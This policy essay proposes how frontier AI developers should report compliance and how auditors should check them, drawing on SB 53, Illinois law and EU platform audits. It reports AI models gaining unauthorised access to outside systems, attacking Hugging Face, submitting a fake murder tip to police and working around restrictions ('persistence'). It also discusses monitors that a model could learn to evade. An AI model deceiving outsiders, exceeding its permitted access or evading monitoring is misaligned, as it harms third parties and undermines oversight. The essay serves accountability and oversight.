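Publishing figures on computing power can reveal a company's research strategy, and rivals who see a large shift towards internal use may speed up their own. Charnock and colleagues would let developers publish summaries, give exact figures to regulators, and delay some public details until after a model's release. They would have developers report test scores at each major model update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They concede that the hardest tests are expensive to run and that the best models may be close to the maximum score on some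 of them.

The share of changes reviewed by humans is also easy to game, because an engineer who approves 300 changes a day without reading them still counts as a reviewer. The report would be more informative if it also disclosed how often reviewers rejected or altered a change.

For risk assessments, each row should contain the danger tested for, the threshold as written in the framework, the result, the uncertainty and the decision that followed. Without the threshold, readers can't tell what a developer means by "we found no serious risk." When SB 53 was still a bill, a California Assembly committee analysis described amendments that would require developers to include capability thresholds.

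Developers can still get a reassuring result by testing an early version of a model, giving it poor tools or stopping after a few attempts. The entry therefore has to identify the version tested, the tools and time allowed, and any changes between testing and release. It should also permit the answer "we could not rule this out", because a developer that must choose between "above" and "below" will be tempted to report weak evidence as a pass.

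### Incidents and security

An incident entry should give the dates when the incident happened, when the developer detected it, and when the developer told the authorities, the people affected and the public. Readers can then use the time it took to detect the incident to judge how well the developer monitors its models, and can see how quickly it disclosed what it found. The brief incident reports that states require may not show either of these delays.

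Detection can take months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. The scan missed a batch of transcripts, and the company did not find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

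A company that had never searched would have had no seven-month delay to report, and its record would have looked better. Average detection times have the same flaw because they exclude incidents that nobody finds. The entry should therefore list each delay individually, state how much of its models' activity the developer monitored, and identify any periods when monitoring was off.

Monitoring became a public issue after July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and that one of the models was unreleased. Hugging Face announced the breach days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. In August, state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which cites press reports that monitoring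 systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. A yearly figure for monitoring outages would have given the attorneys general more reliable information than these allegations from unnamed people.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. An annual report limited to "critical safety incidents" would therefore omit one of the year's best-known incidents. OpenAI has since asked California to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The annual report could use the same wording as the reporting threshold for this entry.

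Customers and government agencies need to know what protects model weights, how often authorized outside testers have tried to break in, how many serious weaknesses they found, and how many of those the company failed to fix by its own deadline. The report should also disclose thefts of weights that hurt nobody, which state incident rules leave out. A general security certificate is a poor substitute for these disclosures because it may cover the office email system but not the machines that hold the weights.

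### Staff, computing power and outside views

Figures for safety staff and computing power have the least precedent of the ten entries, although companies have made promises about them. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024 and did not publish how much computing power the team had received, which a yearly figure would have shown.

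The number of safety staff depends on how a developer defines "safety". A developer could double its reported safety staff by counting content moderators or the engineers who train a chatbot to be polite. The figure is more useful if the report breaks it down by function (dangerous-capability tests, monitoring, security, and research on controlling models) and restates last year's number whenever the definition changes. Even then, it measures effort, and a large team with no power to delay a release may achieve very little.

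The report should name any outside evaluators and state who paid them, how long they had, which version of the model they tested and whether they could publish freely. Under state law, large developers must describe the extent of evaluators' involvement, but a company could still present three days of testing through a public interface as independent evaluation. Access makes a large difference to what evaluators can find. Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Evaluators should write their own conclusions for the report so that the developer cannot quote only the most favorable findings.

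The last entry covers concerns raised by staff. SB 53 already requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reports of catastrophic danger or legal violations, and to share the reports with directors every quarter, so companies already have this information. The public needs totals by subject and outcome: how many concerns led to a change, how many the company rejected and why, and how many remain open. A low total may mean that employees had few concerns or that they were afraid to raise them. Legislators should not treat a high total as a bad mark, or companies will find ways to discourage employees from using the channel.

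### A developer with forty commitments

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkmoor, made 40 binding commitments for 2027 and kept 37. It published one change to its framework four days late, and twelve employees finished their yearly security training a month late. It also released a model, L-4, without first running the biological-weapons evaluation it had promised. Larkmoor's press office announced that the company was "92.5% compliant".

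The percentage is calculated correctly, but it gives the late training and the missing evaluation equal weight, even though only the missing evaluation left the company not knowing whether its new product could help somebody make a weapon. Another developer that sent ten routine notices late would score 75% and might well be safer.

The number is also easy to change. If Larkmoor split ten of the commitments it kept into five smaller ones each, it would have kept 77 of 80, or 96.25%, without doing anything differently. And if nine of the 37 commitments originally counted as kept depended on conditions that never arose, it kept 28 of the 31 that applied, or about 90%. Weighting commitments by importance wouldn't solve the problem, because the developer would probably choose the weights.

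A better summary would read: "Larkmoor broke three commitments. In one case it released a model before checking whether the model could help users make biological weapons." The full entry could look like this.

| Field | Larkmoor's entry |
|---|---|
| **Commitment** | Item 17, framework version 2.1: "We will complete a biological-weapons evaluation of every frontier model before release." |
| **Status** | Broken for one of four releases |
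| **What happened** | Larkmoor released L-4 on 3 March 2027. It ran the evaluation from 20 to 26 March. |
| **Exposure** | About 4 million people had access during the 23 days before the evaluation ended. The usual biological filters were on. |
| **Cause** | A supplier's test system failed in February. The release manager relied on the result for the previous model, L-3, and the release process did not require proof of a new test. |
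| **Detection and report** | A member of the safety team noticed on 19 March, 16 days after release. Larkmoor told the attorney general on 22 March. |
| **Result** | L-4 scored below the threshold for extra safeguards. A search of usage records from before 26 March found no successful attempt to get around the filters, but such searches can miss things. |
| **Correction** | Since 5 April, the release system has blocked every launch until the safety team records a result. Larkmoor has made two releases since then, and both had results on file. |
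| **Withheld** | Test questions and scores on individual tasks, which could help someone build a weapon. The confidential annex contains them under item 17. |

The test result does not change the status. Larkmoor had no way of knowing on 3 March that L-4 would pass, and a company that treats a lucky outcome as compliance will probably skip the test again. Two releases are also too few to show that the correction works. An attorney general can still act on the entry, starting by requesting the March usage records and the release manager's emails.

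Larkmoor's lawyers would dislike the line about the cause because a plaintiff could quote it to show that the failure lay in the release process and not with a single careless employee. They would prefer "due to a third-party technical issue", which is true but tells the reader almost nothing.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Real breaches are rarely as clear as Larkmoor's. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, just over a month after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates models by how much harm they could enable. In the model's system card, OpenAI says this was the first release it treated as "High" for cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

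Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore California law. The group argued that a High cybersecurity rating triggered further safeguards against misalignment, which here means a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

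OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, which it said requires the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that indirect tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. Fortune (2026) also quoted the company as listing safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities among the precautions it took with the model.

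But OpenAI also called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card released with the model. The Midas Project thought the company should have clarified it sooner. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the text ambiguous. The critics added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

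OpenAI may well be right about what its authors meant, but its handling of the evidence is harder to follow. It assumed the worst on cybersecurity when the tests were inconclusive, but accepted indirect tests on autonomy as good enough to leave the safeguards off. There may be a sound reason for the difference, such as much clearer results on autonomy, but the public exchange did not include one.

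The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding on the allegation appears to have followed. Nolan suggested it could become the first test of the new law.

If the only options were "kept" and "broken", OpenAI could have marked this commitment "kept" in good faith, and a reader would have learned nothing. The fuller status entry would read "not triggered, on OpenAI's reading". It would quote the sentence in the framework, give the date OpenAI settled on that reading, and list the autonomy tests with their results and any dissent in the advisory group. The log of changes would also have to include clarifications published elsewhere, since this one appeared in a system card. These disclosures would show whether OpenAI had adopted its reading before it needed it, which is what an enforcer would most want to know, though they would not settle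 who was right.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 entered a made-up tip in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip included the line "I may have information regarding this case" and a claim to remember someone who matched the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

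Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it occurred. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and published an account on 9 October. The police called the full "two-month delay" unacceptable, but only the nine days after detection were a matter of choice. The state deadlines for critical safety incidents probably did not apply, because the tip injured nobody and the model had not deceived its developer.

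Anthropic could reasonably argue that the fake murder tip its model sent to Philadelphia police did little harm. The tip went to spam and never reached a detective. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) places it among several kinds of behaviour that had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the company's earlier cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic shut down the automated process responsible and added a validation step for future tests, according to the police account in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). It also turned off internet access for all internal testing of Claude until it could show that its monitoring would catch such actions. No law appears to have required Anthropic to publish any of this.

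A model had posed as a witness to a homicide, and a better-written account might have sent detectives after an innocent person. The police replied, in effect, that their own safeguards had limited the damage and that Anthropic could take no credit for them.

The tip also shows a limit of reporting by commitment. Unless Anthropic had promised that its models would not submit false information to outsiders, the incident broke no promise, and a table of 40 commitments could show every one as met. The incident belongs in the incident entry, so the threshold for that entry has to include deceptive or unauthorised actions towards third parties even when the harm is slight. Reporting every minor case in full would overwhelm readers, so these could appear as counts by type with one example of each. Anthropic grouped its cases in much this way, into four categories.

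The grouping is useful because it shows a pattern. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that most of the behaviours were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task. The Philadelphia tip looks more like a gap in the instructions. Persistence calls for changes to training, while a gap in the instructions calls for tighter test rules. An entry that gave "unintended model behaviour" as the cause of both would hide this difference.

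### What a company may withhold

Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations its models had affected and limited the detail about each case, to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The organisations had also asked not to be named. The police department then published its own account. That seems fair, because the secrecy was meant to protect the affected organisation, which was free to give it up.

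California's SB 53 offers a starting point for redaction rules. It lets a developer remove what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These grounds are sensible, but they protect different people, and "trade secrets" could cover nearly anything a company would rather not discuss.

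A useful check is to ask what a stranger could do with the information. There is a case for secrecy if they could use it to build a weapon, break into a system or copy a product, but not if they could only use it to criticise the company.

| Information | Whom secrecy protects | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and detailed results from weapons tests | The public | Confidential annex |
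| How monitors recognise misbehaviour | The public | Confidential annex, with a public summary of how well they performed |
| An unfixed flaw in another organisation's system | That organisation and its users | Confidential annex until the flaw is fixed, then public |
| Identity of an employee who raised a concern | The employee | Neither, unless the employee agrees |
| Computing power spent on an unreleased model | The company, from its rivals | Confidential annex, then public after a delay |
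| Size of the safety team | The company, from criticism | Public |
| The fact, date and cause of a missed test | The company, from criticism and lawsuits | Public |

Details of monitoring should be kept secret because the models themselves could use them, as could human attackers. Charnock and colleagues note that a misaligned model might exploit what developers disclose to evade their safeguards, and text published on the internet can end up in the data that trains the next model.

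Charnock and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that summaries can spare a company some public embarrassment but cannot stop a regulator from finding its practices alarming. They argue that companies are better off learning of such problems early. That is true of a company that intends to fix the problems, but a company with no such intention would want secrecy mainly to avoid embarrassment, and the law should give that reason no weight.

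*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a governance template for the nuclear industry, by Decker and Rauhut, that calls for records transparent enough to satisfy outsiders while still protecting sensitive information. Interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers suggested that such records could reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. Opinions about nuclear operators are fairly weak evidence for AI companies, but they count against the assumption that keeping careful records can only hurt a company.

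The developer would publish the report and give the regulator a confidential annex with the same numbering, so that item 17 in one matches item 17 in the other. Every item in the annex must have a public entry that gives at least a status and a date. Without that rule, developers would gradually move awkward material into the annex until the public report was little more than promotional material. The regulator also needs the power to reject redactions and enough technical staff to judge when to do so.

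Collecting the annexes in one government office would be risky because together they would describe the weak points of every major AI developer. Each developer could instead keep the most sensitive pages on its own premises, where officials could inspect them. On the day of publication, it could file a cryptographic hash of the full text, which is a short code that changes if even one character of the document changes. The regulator could then check years later that the text had not been altered, without having kept a copy.

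## Who checks the report

Larkmoor wrote the entry on its missing biological-weapons evaluation itself, and the entry helps readers only if it is accurate. The usual way to check a company's own account is an audit, in which an independent examiner compares the company's conduct or statements with a written standard and gives an opinion on whether they match. For an annual compliance report, the standard would be the law and the developer's own framework.

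### What an audit can establish

Auditors' professional standards recognise two levels of assurance, the degree of confidence attached to an opinion. For limited assurance, an auditor mainly interviews staff, reads documents and looks for inconsistent figures, then reports that nothing they found suggests the company's statement is wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must collect enough evidence to say positively that the company complied in all material respects. This is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, because a careful auditor can still miss a good forgery.

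Suppose Larkmoor had hidden its lapse and claimed that it evaluated all four of its 2027 models before release. An auditor giving limited assurance would ask the release manager for the results and receive four sheets. The auditor might not notice that one of them was the old result for L-3. An auditor giving reasonable assurance would also check the computer logs for a sample of releases. If the sample included L-4, the logs would show that its evaluation began 17 days after launch. Reasonable assurance costs more because the auditor needs access to the logs and people who can read them.

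Even reasonable assurance covers only the question the auditor asked. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. The former examine whether a company followed its framework, while the latter examine whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, can contain the risk. An auditor can give reasonable assurance about compliance but not about whether a model is safe, because there is no agreed safety standard to audit against.

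Vague commitments are hard to audit as well as to report on, so Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list the ones worded too loosely to assess. The list would add little work to any audit and would show readers how much of the framework the reviewers' opinion covers.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a different scale for AI, with four levels that depend largely on how much the auditor has to take on trust. They call level 1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. At level 4, an auditor could rule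 out material deception by the company. They say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

The accountants' levels do not correspond exactly to these four. An auditor might give reasonable assurance on one narrow point, such as the date of a test, with only level 1 access to everything else. A published opinion should therefore state both the accountants' level and the access the auditor had.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in demand for audits. But they are frank about what auditors cannot yet do. They also want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days. A yearly audit of past conduct stays valid for longer, as long as nobody reads it as a statement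 about the models now on sale.

### The Illinois audit, step by step

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois audit requirement into law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement takes effect in January 2028, but a company that has just become a large frontier developer has 90 days before it must comply.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, the developer picks the auditor and pays the fee. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the audit's result. No public body has to approve the developer's choice, and one firm may keep the job indefinitely. The act doesn't clearly bar an auditor from selling the developer other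 services, such as model testing. A court would have to decide whether those fees amount to a financial interest.

The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of anything it published under the act. It may make the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict copying or note-taking. Caution is justified, since one study that Homewood and colleagues cite counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. But an auditor who cannot keep copies will find it hard to prove later what it saw.

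Besides a finding on whether the developer substantially complied and an account of any material deviations, the auditor's report must contain:

- any recommendations for how the developer can comply better;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has designated and empowered senior people to carry out its duties;
- the auditor's methods, the kind of information it reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

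The assessment of internal controls may be the most valuable part, because it requires an outsider to look into whether those controls work in practice. A developer can name a head of safety in its framework and then let the product team overrule that person.

The lead auditor signs to certify the results. The act does not penalize the auditor if the certification is wrong, because its fines apply only to developers. A careless auditor still risks its reputation, and perhaps a claim under another law.

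The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and send that copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. They may ask for access to the report itself, but the developer may redact that version too. The officials who decide whether to sue could therefore see little more than the public does, at least until they open a formal investigation. The developer must keep the full text while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

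The act does not set a level of assurance. It refers only to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which allow both limited and reasonable assurance, and it leaves "substantially" undefined. The first auditors and their clients will largely decide how demanding the audit is. The table compares the act's audit with the least and most demanding of the three approaches that Homewood and colleagues set out for voluntary reviews.

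| | Minimalist review | Comprehensive review | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer** | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm with domain experts | Any competent firm with experience of using frontier safety experts |
| **Evidence** | How the company says it is organised | That, plus its procedures, daily practice and technical systems | All materials reasonably necessary |
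| **Yardstick** | The framework as written | The framework broken down into detailed controls | The act's requirements, including compliance with the framework |
| **Publication** | The fact that a review took place | Summary for the public, details for key stakeholders | Summary and redacted report |
| **Effect on releases** | None | Some wait until the company complies in key areas | None |
| **Timing** | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Yearly |

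Illinois comes close to the comprehensive version on evidence and publication. It is weakest on consequences, since a developer could release its next model the day after receiving a damning audit. The attorney general could sue over the breaches, but only for the modest fines already described.

Few firms can do this work well. Homewood and colleagues judge that the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience of compliance audits but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research are small and know frontier AI but have little experience of compliance audits. A team drawn from both would have the necessary expertise, although it might be unclear who is responsible for a mistake. The Illinois competence rule seems to allow such teams, because an accounting firm may contract the technical experts it lacks.

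Law firms are already advising developers on how to prepare. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the audit requirement takes effect. A trial would help developers fix problems early, but a less honest developer could also use it to identify and avoid the stricter auditors.

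### Europe's audits of online platforms

The closest precedent already in force is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Like the AI laws, it requires companies to manage large, loosely defined risks and prove that they have done so.

Each year a platform must assess the systemic risks its service creates, including risks to fundamental rights, elections and public health, and take measures against them. It must also hire an independent auditor to assess, with "a reasonable level of assurance", whether it complies, a standard that *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) quotes from the act. The auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and any opinion other than "positive" must include recommendations and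 a timetable, according to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023). The platform then writes an implementation report in which it either adopts the recommendations or explains why it has not. It must publish the risk assessment, the audit and the implementation report.

Article 41 of the DSA requires a compliance function independent of the business side. Its head must be a senior manager who reports directly to the management body (roughly, the board) and can warn it about risks or breaches. The company cannot remove this person without the management body's approval. The American AI laws require no such post, so a developer's chief executive could dismiss a head of compliance without asking the board, unless company rules require its approval.

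In the first round, published in late 2024, 18 of 19 audits contained negative conclusions, with Wikipedia the exception, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the second round, a year later, 19 of the 23 services with published audits received negative opinions. Stripchat received a positive opinion, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Facebook and Instagram fell into none of these three groups. KPMG notes that two other platforms, Temu and XNXX, had published no audit by December 2025.

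These totals are a poor measure of how badly the platforms behaved, because one failed duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative. The results for individual duties are more informative. KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* finds that the second-round auditors most often failed platforms on Article 16(5), which requires platforms to tell people promptly what they decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision. The auditors gave a negative opinion on that duty in 43% of the reports. KPMG audits some of the platforms itself, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate its clients' failures.

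Auditors were far more lenient on the risk duties, which matter most for AI. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that X was the only service with a negative conclusion on assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Most auditors checked that a process existed and that the paperwork was in order. For example, platforms must assess risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when this duty applies, but they did not say whether a particular launch should have triggered it.

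*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) explains part of the leniency of the first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. In its audit of Facebook, EY mostly copied the legal text as its criterion and used Facebook's definitions of vague terms where Facebook had provided them. EY's contract with Meta said it would give no opinions on legal interpretation. The audit reports described little hands-on testing. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any opinion on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms, which create many of the risks.

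The auditors also left gaps, and readers learned least about the duties where a regulator already suspected a breach. EY expressed no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok, because the European Commission was investigating the companies on those points and might hold evidence that the auditors hadn't seen. An industry group of large accounting firms had recommended this approach. Holznagel finds no legal basis for it, and Albert suspects that the firms feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

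X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was not part of that group and gave its conclusions anyway. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, moderation and advertising contributed to risk. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but never produced it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired BDO for the second round. BDO followed the industry guidance and withheld its conclusions on the matters under investigation. Albert can't prove that X switched auditors to avoid a second critical audit, but the switch would fit that motive.

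Of the original 19, only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the rounds. Liberties, a civil liberties group, compared the two sets of risk reports and found no meaningful change in how platforms described and addressed threats to elections and civic debate. Tech Policy Press' *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* did find shifts in how platforms wrote about hate speech, information integrity and diversity as American politics changed. Many platforms were still changing their methods or report layouts, which made the years hard to compare.

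Enforcement was slow. By KPMG's count after the second round, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations. It had closed three, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. It fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for breaches of transparency rules, after a two-year investigation. X's handling of systemic risk, which FTI had strongly criticized, was then still under investigation. The Commission relies on its own findings when it imposes fines, so these figures don't show that audits led to any penalty.

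The audits still produced some useful facts. Readers of EY's report learned that Facebook takes "timely" to mean 72 hours when it handles complaints, and that it temporarily restricts frequent offenders only after seven violations in a year. Outsiders can now argue about those figures.

An AI audit could repeat most of these weaknesses. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor who accepted OpenAI's reading of its own framework would have found no breach, and an auditor who followed the European practice would have reached no conclusion if the attorney general had opened an investigation. Illinois could prevent both outcomes by requiring auditors to explain how they interpret each disputed commitment and to reach a conclusion even when officials are investigating the same facts.

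The timetable is slow as well. EY's second audit of Google's services covered the year to 31 May 2025, and EY finished it on 27 August, according to Google's implementation report. The platforms published their reports in late November. A breach in the first week of June 2024 would have become public almost 18 months later.

### When the company picks and pays its auditor

X's change of auditor illustrates an old complaint about private auditing, that an auditor who depends on a company for its fee will try to please it. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge the danger and think it may be worse for small auditors, because one large client can make up much of their revenue. Auditors of frontier AI developers have only a handful of potential clients, all of them large. Evaluation firms also need access to developers' unreleased models for their research, and they could lose that access if they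 lose a client.

Auditors also have a reputational reason to be strict, since a company gains little from the approval of an auditor that nobody trusts. The European results also show that paid auditors will deliver bad news. Platforms chose and paid all of those auditors, many of which had existing relationships with them, as Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* reports. Nearly every platform still failed on something. But the auditors were toughest on duties with a clear test, and some of those failures, such as a late notice, are fairly cheap to fix. They gave platforms the benefit of the doubt on the vague and expensive duties, where a wish to please the client would do the most damage.

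The best test of the complaint comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to obtain a yearly environmental audit, and they chose and paid the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to try a different system for two years. They took 473 plants and randomly selected 233 for new rules:

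- the regulator assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- engineers from independent technical colleges went back and rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' pollution readings;
- in the second year, auditors with more accurate readings earned more.

The other 240 plants kept the old system, and the researchers took their own measurements there too. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain by faulty instruments.

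Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from differences between the auditors. In response, plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. In 2015 Gujarat made random assignment part of its regular audit system.

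The AI rules contain almost none of this, and neither does the DSA.

| Change in Gujarat | Illinois audit | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator assigns the auditor** | No, the developer chooses | No, the platform chooses |
| **Central fund pays** | No, the developer pays | No, the platform pays |
| **Fixed fee** | The parties agree a fee, which may not depend on the result | Same |
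| **Independent rechecks of a sample** | No | No |
| **Higher pay for accuracy** | No | No |

A ban on result-based fees stops clients from paying auditors more for a favorable report, but Gujarat's plants got favorable reports without such fees. An auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the client. The DSA goes a little further than Illinois. It bars auditors who sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year, and it bars any firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.

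Gujarat's results may not fully apply to frontier AI. The experiment introduced its changes as a package, so we can't tell precisely how much each one contributed. A second engineer can check a smokestack reading, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. Random assignment also works best with many interchangeable auditors, which frontier AI doesn't have.

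Rechecks would be the easiest change to borrow, because much of an annual compliance report consists of dates, logs and test results. Suppose an auditor wrongly passes three of a developer's 40 commitments, and officials pick eight of the 40 at random for a second team to examine. The chance that the second team examines none of the three is (32 × 31 × 30) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38), or about 50%. If this happened three years in a row, the chance that none of the wrong passes would ever be examined is about 13%. An auditor that depends on its reputation would probably not take that risk. The second team would need to see the original evidence, so the auditor or the developer would have to preserve it.

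Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement on a larger scale, in which a non-profit body would set standards for AI auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the organisation that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. They also want standard contract terms, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

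Illinois already requires large developers to share the cost of administering the act, and legislators could create a central fund by adding auditors' fees to that charge. The state could then keep a list of qualified teams and assign them by lot, excluding any with a conflict of interest. With perhaps five teams on the list, the draw would be less random than Gujarat's, but developers would no longer hire their own auditors.

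### Auditors inside the developers

Six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed to hire an outside auditor by the White House's deadline of 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, each company is to announce a roadmap for technical safety controls and form an internal team to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

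These pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies hire their own auditors, as in Illinois. Each company is to do so a month before it must have the standards in place, so an auditor who starts in early January could examine the company's published framework but not the new controls.

An auditor who works inside the company would see more than one who visits once a year. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. California lawmakers now want to require a version of this from the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Embedded auditing suits AI because much of the risk arises before release, when an outsider has no product to test. But an auditor who spends every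 day with the staff may come to share their views. It would help to rotate auditors regularly and to have someone other than the developer employ them.

Even an auditor with full access depends on employees to point out which files to open and explain what they mean. A dispute at OpenAI has made it less clear how freely employees can do this. In early October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details of what the three had done.

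Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He had been METR's technical contact for the investigation and replied that talking to METR was his job. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that the company was still writing its internal policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

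The other two cases had less to do with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says that board members and senior executives knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked the company to remove that access when she no longer needed it, and later opened a sensitive message by accident. She says she reported this within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

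Outsiders can't tell who is right. Companies have secrets that employees should not share with evaluators, and OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing such secrets. But its public statement is too general for other employees to work out what they may tell METR. The three researchers feared that their former colleagues would now keep quiet. They asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations and to keep its promise to embed auditors. Homewood and colleagues had already noted in 2025 that employees may hold back from reviewers if they fear retaliation or are unsure what their confidentiality agreements allow.

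The Illinois act gives auditors access to "materials" but does not mention interviews with staff. Its whistleblower section protects safety employees who report a danger or violation to the state, to federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to the auditor. An employee who told the auditor about a skipped test would be protected only if another law applied. Legislators could fix this by covering reports to the auditor and giving auditors the right to interview staff without a manager in the room. Developers would still need to say in advance which secrets are off limits and how an auditor can challenge that decision.

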